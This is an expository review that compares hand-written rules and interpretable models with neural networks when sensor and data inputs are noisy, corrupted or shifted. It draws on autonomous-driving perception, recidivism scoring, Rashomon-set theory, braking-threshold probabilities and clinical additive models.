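# Rule-Based and Interpretable Models Against Learned Systems Under Uncertain Inputs

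## The claim, the terms and the kinds of input uncertainty

Driverless vehicles, aircraft and patient monitors all have to estimate the state of the world from sensor readings that are never quite right. Broadly, engineers can either write the decision logic for this themselves, as conditions, thresholds or geometry, which gives a rule-based system, or train a model on examples. Learned perception is the usual term for using a trained model to turn raw sensor data (images, laser points, radar, heart traces) into statements about the world. The model is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters set during training.

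The choice between rule-based and learned systems matters for safety because an inspector can read a rule but generally cannot read a neural network. Engineers who want a readable system often hear that it will cope less well with noisy, incomplete or unfamiliar inputs. That warning combines several claims, some of which hold for one kind of input but not another.

### The terms, applied to one task

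A rule-based system for detecting whether something stands in a vehicle's path might use a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest surface in each of many directions. The engineer defines a corridor slightly wider than the vehicle and writes a rule that the vehicle must brake if any laser point lies inside the corridor, above the road surface and nearer than the braking distance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same requirement, for a factory robot that must not collide with a person, as its example of a requirement that is easy to write.

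Such a rule is highly inspectable. Inspectability is the extent to which a person can determine from the system itself what it will do and why. However, *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) points out that although a single rule may be easy to interpret, the logical relations along a chain of rules are often hard to follow, so a large rule base can be opaque.

An interpretable model is learned from data and has a structure that a person can read. For the path task, an engineer could reduce each recorded scene to a few quantities (the number of laser points in the corridor, their height, the closing speed) and have an algorithm build a short decision tree from scenes with known answers. The algorithm would set the thresholds from the data, and a reader could still trace every decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*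 (Rudin, 2018) describes such models as constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or obey known structure in the domain. For example, the model could be constrained so that the estimated danger never falls as an obstacle gets closer. Rudin adds that no single definition of interpretability fits every field.

A black box for the same task would be a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs the probability that a person is in the way. Nobody can follow its decision process by reading its parameters. Rudin also applies the term to proprietary models whose owners keep them secret. That is a different problem, because an owner can end the secrecy by publishing the model, but a large network would still be unreadable after publication.

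A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after a black box has been trained, and it accounts for the black box's output, for instance with a heat map of the pixels that most affected the answer. Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Even a correct heat map may tell an inspector little. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, also distinguish a model whose mechanism is transparent from one whose outputs someone rationalises after the fact.

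### The argument that only a trained model can do it

The strong version of the claim is about camera images. Ferreira and colleagues say that in highly uncontrolled settings such as self-driving cars, deep neural networks "must be used to detect pedestrians in RGB images" (ordinary colour images), because no other approach can obtain the information.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that engineers can fully specify what each component should do. Drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they argued that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". A vehicle moving among people has to recognise human categories, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest.

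Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, illustrate this with the concept "pedestrian". Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian. That condition is sufficient, but it misses a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is behind a sign. A height under eight feet is a necessary condition that nearly every pedestrian satisfies, but so does a dustbin. No known condition is both necessary and sufficient. Salay and Czarnecki also describe what they call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition looks precise in formal logic, but it refers to legs, arms and torsos, which have no definition in terms of pixels either, so the rule's author still has to find a way to recognise them.

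This is a good argument, but it doesn't fully justify the word "must", because it shows only that pedestrian detection needs examples, not that it needs a deep neural network. Salay and Czarnecki cite an older method, the deformable part model, which represents a body as a flexible arrangement of parts. It learns partly from examples, its representation is readable, and researchers have used it successfully to detect pedestrians. The argument also leaves room for partial definitions. Salay and colleagues recommend ordinary programming wherever engineers can specify a function fully. Elsewhere, they recommend a learned component combined with whatever written constraints are available, such as a height limit to discard false detections.

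Training does not supply the missing definition either, because a training set is finite and may not represent the conditions of use. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes simulation tests that changed one property of a scene at a time and found that a pedestrian detector failed systematically on children. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that full verification is also impossible without a specification. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still assumes that learned modules lack specifications. It instead uses a "perception contract", which gives the set of outputs the module may produce for each true state of the system.

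### The argument that the choice is a false one

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. The argument is mainly about tabular data in which each column stands for something a person could name. Once such data has been sensibly prepared, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often perform no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. In a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, Rudin found at most a 1% difference between algorithms on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it.

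The best-known example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate a person's risk of being arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm, trained on records from Broward County, Florida, produced a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models make correct and mistaken predictions at similar rates.

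The example also involves input uncertainty, because people type the COMPAS answers in by hand. Rudin notes that if each item has a 1% chance of a typing error, more than half of all surveys would contain at least one. Assuming errors are independent, the figure is about 73% for 130 items, compared with about 3% for the three items in the short list. A model that needs fewer inputs has fewer chances of an input error, although each error may matter more.

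COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may appear, because experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if its owner disclosed it. The comparison is therefore between a short list of rules learned from data and a long, secret questionnaire. Rudin's broader case rests on other studies of recidivism, in which standard machine-learning tools and interpretable ones performed about equally well.

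Authors sympathetic to Rudin's view also draw a border around it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article from a business school, reports that a readable model cost no accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 benchmark datasets, and then concedes that for images, audio and video a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option. Rudin concedes less: deep learning has brought major gains in vision, but designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. (Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and decide from those, are one attempt.)

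The two camps disagree about different things. Ferreira and colleagues compare trained models with everything else. Rudin compares readable models with opaque ones, and the readable ones are nearly all trained. Even the three-rule list, which looks as if an official wrote it, was extracted from data by an algorithm. Pedestrian detection could therefore need a trained model without needing an opaque one. Likewise, even if Rudin were right about all tabular data, that would not show that rules an engineer writes by hand would do as well.

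### Three claims in one

"Rules cannot handle uncertainty" may mean that rules do worse than learned systems even on clean inputs, that their performance drops more as inputs deteriorate, or that they cannot do the task at all. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others, and in some cases one is true while another is false.

*Bayesian-Symbolic Integration for Uncertainty-Aware Parking Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers added artificial errors to the input features and labels. The rule-based model was less accurate on clean inputs but held up relatively well as errors were added, though a model with lower accuracy also has less to lose. Combinations of rules with a neural network did best. On radar recordings of hand gestures, *Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) reports F1 scores, which balance missed detections against false ones,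 of about 90% for a readable rule list and 95% for a recurrent neural network. The rule list did noticeably worse but was still workable on this data.

The idea that rules fail abruptly has a basis in older expert systems, which compare stored facts with the conditions of their rules. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* gives the rule "if the motor is hot, shut the motor down". If the stored fact is "the motor is running hot", the rule does not fire because the wording does not match exactly. A rule that uses a threshold on measured temperature avoids this problem, but its output still changes abruptly at the threshold. Trained models can also fail suddenly. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) warns of performance "cliffs" in systems built on modern machine learning, where performance collapses with little warning.

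### What can go wrong with an input

How easily someone can write a rule depends largely on whether the system receives measured variables or raw signals. A measured variable is a number with a fixed meaning, such as a speed or a blood pressure, and a rule can refer to it directly. A raw signal consists of many values that mean little on their own. The same pixel brightness, for example, can come from a coat, a wall or the sky. Laser scans fall in between because they contain many raw values, but each point is a distance in a known direction, so an engineer can write the corridor rule. The useful test is whether someone can state the decision in terms of the values the sensor provides.

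Input uncertainty is any gap between what the system receives and the true state of the world. The table gives examples for the path task.

| Kind | Measured variable (distance to nearest object) | Raw signal (camera image) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Readings scatter by a few centimetres | Grain in low light |
| Corruption | A calibration fault makes every reading half a metre too long | Fog, frost on the lens, motion blur |
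| Missing values | No reading arrives | Part of the frame is blank |
| Ambiguity | The distance is right, but a plastic bag and a rock give the same number | A parked van hides half of a person |
| Distribution shift | Engineers set the braking threshold on dry roads; the road is now icy | Training images show summer clothes; people now wear winter coats |
| Deliberate manipulation | Someone sends the sensor false echoes | Someone paints lines on the road that resemble lane markings |

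Researchers classify input uncertainty in different ways. Ferreira and colleagues group camera faults and bad weather as one kind of distribution shift, in which the input's appearance changes but its content does not. They put winter coats and overturned trucks in another kind, in which the objects themselves have unusual attributes or surroundings. The distinction matters in practice because a backup sensor helps with a broken camera but not with winter coats. They treat true novelty separately, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs and so cannot label it correctly. The corridor rule doesn't use categories, so it would brake for the dog as it would for any other solid object the laser detects.

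*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) identifies two sources of ambiguity. The concept may be vague, so that the people who label the training images disagree about what counts as an example of it. Distance and obstruction may also limit the information that reaches the sensor, in which case rules and networks lack the same information.

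Deliberate manipulation needs a different measure from the other kinds of input uncertainty, because a classifier that does well on average can still do very badly in the worst case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives the standard definitions. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a set of corruptions c such as fog and blur. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y over all changes δ below some small size, so it describes the worst case that an attacker could construct against that classifier.

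### Performance and robustness as separate figures

Suppose a neural network scores 95% on clear images and 80% in fog, while a readable model falls from 75% to 70%. The readable model is more robust in the sense that it loses five points rather than fifteen, but it is still ten points less accurate in fog. If both continued to decline linearly, they would meet at 65% when conditions were twice as bad, and the readable model would be ahead beyond that point. Real systems may not decline linearly, however, because their accuracy can drop abruptly.

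Hendrycks and Dietterich built this distinction into their benchmark, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to a standard set of photographs. For each type, they add up a network's errors across the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early deep network used as the baseline. The average over all types, expressed as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. A second measure subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, so it measures only the decline caused by corruption. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the measure of decline barely changed. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mainly because it did better on all images. Both networks are now old, but a comparison that reports a single figure can still fail to separate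 a smaller decline from better overall accuracy.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines a related pair of measures. Relative robustness is how much a modification raises a given model's accuracy under shifted conditions. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. A useful modification has to raise both measures, because one that lowered ordinary accuracy and left accuracy under shift unchanged would improve effective robustness without any practical benefit.

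The system's performance in the worst permitted conditions determines how many obstacles it misses there. The rate at which performance declines as conditions worsen indicates how far a safety engineer can trust a good fair-weather result in other conditions.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Differences in training data can determine the result of a comparison. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) reports that networks trained on corrupted images tended to do better on corrupted tests and worse on clean ones. If a network has trained on recordings made in fog and the person writing a rule has seen only clear-weather recordings, a test in fog mostly measures that difference in exposure. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions used in the test, and ask researchers who do it to disclose it.

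A comparison of rules and networks also requires matching sensors. If a rule using laser data outperforms a network using camera images in the dark, the laser may be the reason. An engineer choosing between two complete products can reasonably compare them as they are, but that comparison cannot show whether rules or networks cope better with darkness.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise, and comparisons are usually biased against readable models. Rudin asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never attempt an interpretable model. The choice of readable model can also matter. In the radar study, an alternative readable model, MIRA, scored 79.7%, and the gap between the two readable models was about twice the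 gap between the better one and the neural network. Rudin accepts that good interpretable models take more computation and more expert time, and an honest comparison should report both.

Finally, both systems must do the same task, which is harder to ensure in the path example than it looks. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that separating objects from non-objects may be enough for avoiding obstacles, and that engineers may be able to specify this task fully even though they cannot do so for "pedestrian". A written rule that detects objects therefore does an easier task than a network that detects pedestrians. The easier task may still be the one that safety depends on, since a vehicle that stops for every solid object in its path also stops for people. However, it gives the planner less information. If an object is labelled as a pedestrian, the planner can allow for sudden changes of direction.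 Without that label, it has to treat every object cautiously or risk misjudging some of them. A fair test therefore specifies which task each system does, and counts false negatives (real objects that the system fails to report) separately from needless stops.

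## Theory: what noise does to simple models and to hard rules

Noise affects a readable system differently depending on whether its logic was fitted to data or written by an engineer. When an algorithm fits a model to noisy data, the noise removes much of a complex model's advantage, so a simple one may do as well. But a hand-written rule with a fixed threshold fails whenever noise puts a reading on the wrong side of the threshold, and we can calculate how often that happens with elementary probability.

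### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, tried to explain why simple models so often match complex ones on tabular data. They focus mainly on noise in the labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime within two years depends partly on events nobody can foresee, such as finding a job, so two people with identical records can have different labels. Clerical mistakes add more noise. The paper cites reports of label noise between 8% and 38.5% in real datasets.

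The argument uses two definitions. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees of depth 4, and let L̂(f) be the share of training examples that model f gets wrong. If f̂ is the model in F with the lowest training error, the Rashomon set is

R̂(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

With θ = 0.01, the Rashomon set R̂(F, θ) contains every model in the class F whose error is within one percentage point of the best. For a finite class, the Rashomon ratio is |R̂(F, θ)| / |F|, the fraction of models in the class that are near-best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime, and applied it to data that many models fit about equally well.

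The argument begins with the variance of the loss, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model with error rate L has variance L(1 − L). If each label flips with probability ρ, the error rate becomes L + ρ(1 − 2L). A model that was wrong 10% of the time is therefore wrong 26% of the time when a fifth of the labels flip, and its variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that more label noise always raises the variance, and they extend the proof to noise that affects some groups more than others.

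A higher variance makes training error a worse guide to error on new data. For n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that is near-best on the whole population satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ)),

where R is the set of those models and σ² is the largest variance among them. If σ² rises as in the example, the second term grows by almost half with no change in the amount of data. This is only an upper limit, and an analyst cannot calculate it because it depends on the whole population. An analyst can, however, observe the gap between training and test error by holding back part of the data (cross-validation), and the usual response to a large gap is to choose a simpler class of models. When Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four datasets with the CART algorithm, the tree depth that cross-validation selected fell as they added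 noise.

A larger fraction of the models in the simpler class is near-best. Allowing deeper trees adds bad trees much faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this for fully grown trees, assuming that the leaves of good trees are clearly right more often than wrong and that the data include some features too weak to support a good tree. They also measured the near-best fraction for trees of depth 1 to 7 on 14 datasets and for linear models of increasing size on six, and found that it fell as the class became more complex. An analyst who has moved to a simpler class therefore has a better chance of finding a near-best model that is simpler still, or that meets some other requirement.

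Noise may have this effect even if the analyst never changes the class. As Semenova and colleagues flipped more of the labels in 12 datasets, up to 25%, the number of near-best trees of depth 4 rose on average. They acknowledge that this part of the argument rests mostly on experiments.

A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for an inspector. Semenova and colleagues give an upper limit on how often near-best models disagree, averaged over the training cases: 2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ, where e is the lowest training error. With θ at one percentage point, the limit is 13% when e is 5% and 45% when e is 30%. At the higher error rate, trees with almost the same accuracy could give opposite answers in nearly half of the training cases. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) concludes that, when the ratio is large, the selected model reflects random variation in the data. An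 inspector could follow every decision such a tree makes and still find no good reason for using that tree instead of another.

### The separate result for noisy inputs

Label noise differs from input uncertainty, since a hospital can measure a patient's blood pressure perfectly and still be unable to predict whether the patient will return within a month. For noise in the inputs, Semenova and colleagues prove a narrower result about ridge regression. This method fits a linear model with weights ω by minimising the squared error plus a penalty Cωᵀω, which discourages large weights.

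Adding independent Gaussian noise with variance λ to every training input increases the expected squared error by λωᵀω, because a large weight amplifies the noise in its input. The noise therefore acts like an increase in the penalty from C to C + λ. According to the theorem, the Rashomon ratio increases with λ.

The case of a single input shows why. Let a be the mean squared value of the input and L_max the highest loss the analyst would consider. The near-best weights span a range proportional to √(θ/(a + C)), and the permitted weights span a range proportional to √(L_max/C), so the ratio is

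√((θ/L_max) × C/(a + C)).

With a = 1, raising the effective penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 shrinks the near-best range by 14% and the permitted range by 55%. The ratio of the near-best range to the permitted range nearly doubles, even though there are fewer good models. A higher ratio means that a smaller share of the remaining candidates are much worse than the best one. It does not mean that the model predicts as well as it did before the noise.

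This theorem applies to noise present during training, so it does not cover a model fit to clean readings and then used with a failing sensor.

### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex models, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's own Rashomon effect removes the conflict, because if a dataset admits many good models, some of them are probably simple.

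The word "probably" rests on earlier work by Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, which considers a class of complex models that contains a class of simple ones. If every near-best complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ, and the loss changes smoothly from one model to the next, then every ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. There are therefore at least as many simple near-best models as there are such balls that fit without overlapping.

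Semenova, Rudin and Parr also give an artificial example in which the simple class is a random sample from 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are near-best, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best training error in the simple class is close to the lowest achievable in the complex one. If only 0.1% are near-best, the sample must contain 5,156 models. Real simple classes are not random samples, and they admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify. As an indirect check, they suggest running several standard algorithms on the data. If very different methods reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

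Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because his simple models were too simple or badly fitted. In a linear model, risk must change with age at a constant rate, but in an additive model it can fall and then level off, and a person can still read the relationship from a graph. CART chooses its splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, but newer algorithms do. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even over many runs on different subsamples.

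That finding weakens the case for extending the theory to hand-written rules. The theory concerns whether a good simple model exists. If a purpose-built algorithm usually fails to find one, an engineer choosing thresholds from experience may fail as well.

Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac raised a similar objection to Breiman at the time, describing a readable scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman regarded this result as an exception, while Rudin regards such results as the norm for noisy data. Deciding between these views depends on benchmarks more than on theorems.

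### Clear labels and degraded pixels

Rudin's restatement requires outcomes noisy enough to produce a large Rashomon set, and a simple class whose models can approximate the good complex ones. Rudin accepts that ordinary image recognition fails the noise condition, since the photograph itself determines whether "chair" is a correct label. Complex neural networks dominate on problems of this kind. Rudin and colleagues add that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function produces the labels without noise.

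The paper gives one exception, MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. It has little label noise, yet almost any method does well on it because the classes are far apart. Some image tasks therefore have simple and accurate models even with little noise, because the tasks are easy.

Fog or blur can make a label uncertain given the pixels, even when the labeller knows the right answer. Someone labelling a recording may know from an earlier, clearer frame that a pedestrian is there, but in thick enough fog, a road with a pedestrian and an empty road can produce almost the same image. The problem is then noisy in Rudin's sense, and the gap between complex and simple models should narrow because both lack the same information. In lighter fog, the information is still there but harder to extract, which probably favours the more flexible model.

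The approximation condition is a greater obstacle. Semenova, Rudin and Parr include a mathematical result about functions that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, much as a decision tree is constant within each of its regions. With N cells, such a function can approximate a reasonably smooth function of d inputs with an error at most proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving that limit takes 2^d times as many cells. That is eight times as many for three measured variables, but 2^10,000 times as many, a number with more than 3,000 digits, for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. A small tree might still be able to classify images, because the limit covers a very wide range of functions and a tree can choose its own divisions, but the result gives no reason to expect one. Reducing the pixels to a few meaningful quantities first makes the problem easier, although that step is then the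 hard part of the task.

All of these theorems also assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model is later used on. They do not cover distribution shift, such as fog that appears only after deployment. The theory therefore gives good grounds for trying a readable model on measured variables with uncertain outcomes, but very little support for one that works directly on degraded camera images.

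### A braking threshold with a noisy sensor

A hard rule on a measured variable is simple enough to analyse completely. Suppose a vehicle must brake if the measured distance to an obstacle is below 20 m, and the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m. If the obstacle is at 18 m, the vehicle fails to brake when the reading is at least 2 m too long. An error of 2 m is one standard deviation, so this happens about 16% of the time.

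If the threshold is raised to 24 m, a miss requires an error of at least three standard deviations, which happens 0.13% of the time. However, an obstacle at 26 m, which does not require braking, now triggers a false alarm 16% of the time, so the change has swapped the two error rates.

| Rule | Misses an obstacle at 18 m | False alarm at 26 m |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, threshold 20 m | 16% | 0.13% |
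| One reading, threshold 22 m | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One reading, threshold 24 m | 0.13% | 16% |
| Mean of four readings, threshold 22 m | 0.003% | 0.003% |

A neural network given the same single reading would do no better. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that under this kind of noise, no method of telling 18 m from 26 m can miss less often than a threshold with the same false alarm rate. The errors occur because the two distances can produce the same readings, so a learned system could improve on the rule only by using more information.

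Averaging is one way to use more information. The mean of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 2/√4 = 1 m. Both obstacles are now four standard deviations from the 22 m threshold, and both error rates fall to about 0.003%. The rule needs one extra line of arithmetic and is still easy to read.

This improvement depends heavily on the four errors being independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the mean is about 1.6 m and the miss rate is roughly 0.6%, about 180 times higher than with independent errors. If all four readings share the same error, averaging has no effect and the miss rate returns to 2.3%.

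Averaging also makes the estimate lag behind the true distance. Suppose the vehicle approaches at 15 m/s and the sensor takes ten readings a second. When the obstacle is 18 m away, the four latest readings were taken at true distances of 22.5, 21, 19.5 and 18 m, so their mean is centred on 20.25 m. This lag raises the chance of a miss at that moment from 0.003% to 4%. Kalman filtering, which estimates distance and speed together, is the standard way to correct for it.

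The error rate for one decision also differs from the risk of a collision. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, defines misperception patterns over a whole drive, such as failing to detect objects within 20 m in at least 30% of the drive's moments. With the original 20 m rule and independent errors, four successive readings all miss a stationary obstacle at 18 m only 0.06% of the time. But more readings make a false alarm more likely. If a single reading can trigger the brakes and each has a 16% chance of a false alarm, ten readings produce at least one false alarm 82% of the time.

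A fixed margin can also become too small when conditions change. If rain doubles the standard deviation to 4 m, the cautious 24 m threshold misses an obstacle at 18 m about 7% of the time. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from an acceptable level of risk and limits the probability that the safety zone the vehicle needs is larger than the one it applies. In the braking example, keeping the miss rate at 0.13% in rain would mean moving the threshold from 24 m to 30 m, which would cause more needless stops. The vehicle would also need a reliable estimate of its sensor's current noise.

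### How errors accumulate across conditions

Rules usually combine several conditions. A vehicle might brake only if an object is near, getting closer and in the vehicle's lane. If the system reads each condition correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it reads all three correctly only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time, and this figure falls with each added condition.

The consequences depend on how the rule joins the conditions. With "and", one wrong reading is enough to prevent braking when all three conditions are true, so the rule misses 14% of real cases. False alarms are rarer. The rule fires 4.5% of the time if exactly one condition is false, and about once in 8,000 cases if all three are false. With "or", the rule fires 14% of the time when all three conditions are false, but it almost never misses a case in which all three are true.

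*Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) describes a much larger rule of this kind. Before a car swerves around an obstacle into the oncoming lane, it has to check that the lane is clear. Its map divides the surroundings into cells, and trained classifiers label what they detect in each one. The rule requires every relevant cell to be free of pedestrians, cars and motorcycles, which takes 635 separate checks. Even if each check were correct 99.9% of the time and independent of the others, all 635 would be correct only 53% of the time. In an empty lane, a single false detection blocks the manoeuvre.

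Actual classifiers are much worse than that. Fränzle and Hein report that in poor visibility, object detection rates often fall below two thirds and classification accuracy below 90%. A safety target for the whole vehicle requires an error rate orders of magnitude lower than any individual detector's.

### Rewriting the trigger condition

Fränzle and Hein change the rule rather than the detectors, although better detectors would also help. In a 2023 companion paper with the same main title, Fränzle and Hagemann showed how to prove that a rule misjudges a situation far less often than its detectors misclassify individual objects. Fränzle and Hein's 2024 method searches for a version of the rule with that property.

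The method relies on facts about the world that rule out certain situations. Two versions of a rule are "world-equivalent" if, given perfect perception, they give the same answer in every situation those facts allow. When perception is imperfect, their error rates can differ greatly.

Fränzle and Hein's example concerns flat obstacles in a block of 15 cells in front of the car. The original rule fires if the classifiers report an obstacle in any cell. Suppose every obstacle that matters covers at least six cells. With perfect perception, the number of cells with a reported obstacle is then always zero or at least six, so a rule that requires reports in at least k cells is equivalent to the original for any k from 1 to 6. Fränzle and Hein assume that each classifier reports an obstacle in 85% of occupied cells and 20% of empty cells, and makes errors independently of the others.

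| Cells required (k) | Fires when no obstacle is present | Fires when one six-cell obstacle is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 83.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

The original rule is nearly useless because it fires almost all the time on an empty road. Requiring six cells cuts false activations by a factor of about 16, to well below a single classifier's 20% rate, while keeping the detection rate close to the single classifier's.

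Counting cells is only one way to rewrite a rule. The general method lists every pattern of reports that the classifiers could produce. Some patterns cannot be true, such as an obstacle that covers only three cells, but they can still appear through misperception. The original rule's meaning does not depend on its answer to an impossible pattern, so the method is free to choose whether the rule fires on each one. Each choice to fire adds a known probability to the false activation rate and another to the correct activation rate. Both rates are therefore sums of yes-or-no choices, and a standard integer-programming solver can find the choices that

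maximise the correct activation rate, subject to: false activation rate ≤ r,

where r is the highest acceptable rate. If the solver finds no solution, no equivalent rule can meet the limit. In the 15-cell example, the lowest rate any equivalent rule can reach is 6.1%, so a stricter limit would require better classifiers or further facts, for instance that the cells of an obstacle must adjoin one another.

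The list doubles with each additional classifier report and becomes impractical with well over 20 reports. Fränzle and Hein shorten it by grouping patterns that have equal probabilities. They were still implementing the procedure when they published, and their evidence consists of calculations, not experiments.

Their formulation limits false activations, which are the dangerous error for a manoeuvre such as swerving into another lane. For emergency braking, a missed activation is usually worse. A braking rule that required six cells would ignore 17% of six-cell obstacles, which few engineers would accept in exchange for fewer needless stops. The same optimisation can instead limit misses and minimise false activations. Among the counting rules in the table, a 1% limit on misses would select k = 4 and leave a false activation rate of 35%.

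The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. Fränzle and Hein expect errors in neighbouring cells to be related, but leave the analysis to later work. Glare from a wet road, for example, could produce false reports in many adjacent cells at once. If all 15 cells always went wrong together, the false activation rate would stay at 20% for every k. Fränzle and Hein also expect the improvement to grow exponentially on finer grids, but smaller cells are closer together and so more likely to share errors.

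The rewritten rule depends on the stated facts about obstacles in a way the original did not. These facts are validity conditions, which are assumptions about the sensor and its surroundings under which a proven property holds. If a dangerous obstacle covers only four cells, the rule that requires six detects it about 51% of the time under the same assumptions, whereas the original rule would almost never miss it. An inspector can see the six in the rule and ask where it came from, but someone still has to establish that no smaller obstacle is dangerous.

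## Benchmarks on tabular data and hospital records

Rudin expects a readable model to match a black box on most noisy tabular data, while Breiman thought such results were exceptions. Researchers have since tested both kinds of model on hundreds of datasets, which gives a way to choose between these views. Most of these comparisons take the training and test rows from the same dataset, so both contain the same kinds of noise. A good score therefore shows that a model copes with familiar noise, but it is weak evidence that the model would cope with a sensor that degrades after training or a population that changes.

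### How additive models and sparse trees reach a prediction

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values it reads from the curves. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write the prediction from k inputs as

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k),

where an algorithm learns the shape of each curve g from data. Suppose such a model estimates the chance that a hospital patient will need intensive care within a day. It starts from −5 and adds three values.

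| Input | Reading | Value from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 30 a minute | +2.0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 90 | +1.5 |
| Age | 80 | +0.5 |

The total is −1, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e¹), or 27%. If all three curves had given zero, the probability would have been 0.7%.

An inspector can also work out how a wrong input would change the estimate. If a nurse records the breathing rate as 20, where the curve gives zero, the total falls to −3 and the estimate to 5%. Whatever the other readings are, an error in the breathing rate can't move the total by more than the height of that curve. An inspector can't find a comparable limit by reading a neural network's parameters.

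A sparse decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions. For the same patient it might ask whether the breathing rate is above 24 and, if so, raise an alert. If not, it asks whether the systolic pressure is below 95, and raises an alert only if it is. CART chooses such questions one at a time. An optimised tree comes from a search over whole trees for the lowest value of

training error + λ × number of leaves,

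where a leaf is an end point of the tree and λ is the penalty for each one. The example has three leaves. With λ = 0.01, a fourth leaf is worth adding only if it removes more than one percentage point of training error. To keep the search manageable, the algorithm calculates bounds that rule out large groups of trees at once.

Decision trees and additive models can both struggle when inputs matter only in combination. Suppose two sensors each report an object half the time, independently, and a model must flag every disagreement between them. Neither report predicts a disagreement on its own, so splitting on either sensor first gives CART no improvement. A search over whole trees would find the four-leaf tree that is always right. An additive model with one curve per sensor cannot represent the rule, because its scores for the two kinds of disagreement always have the same sum as its scores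 for the two kinds of agreement. It therefore cannot score both disagreements above both agreements.

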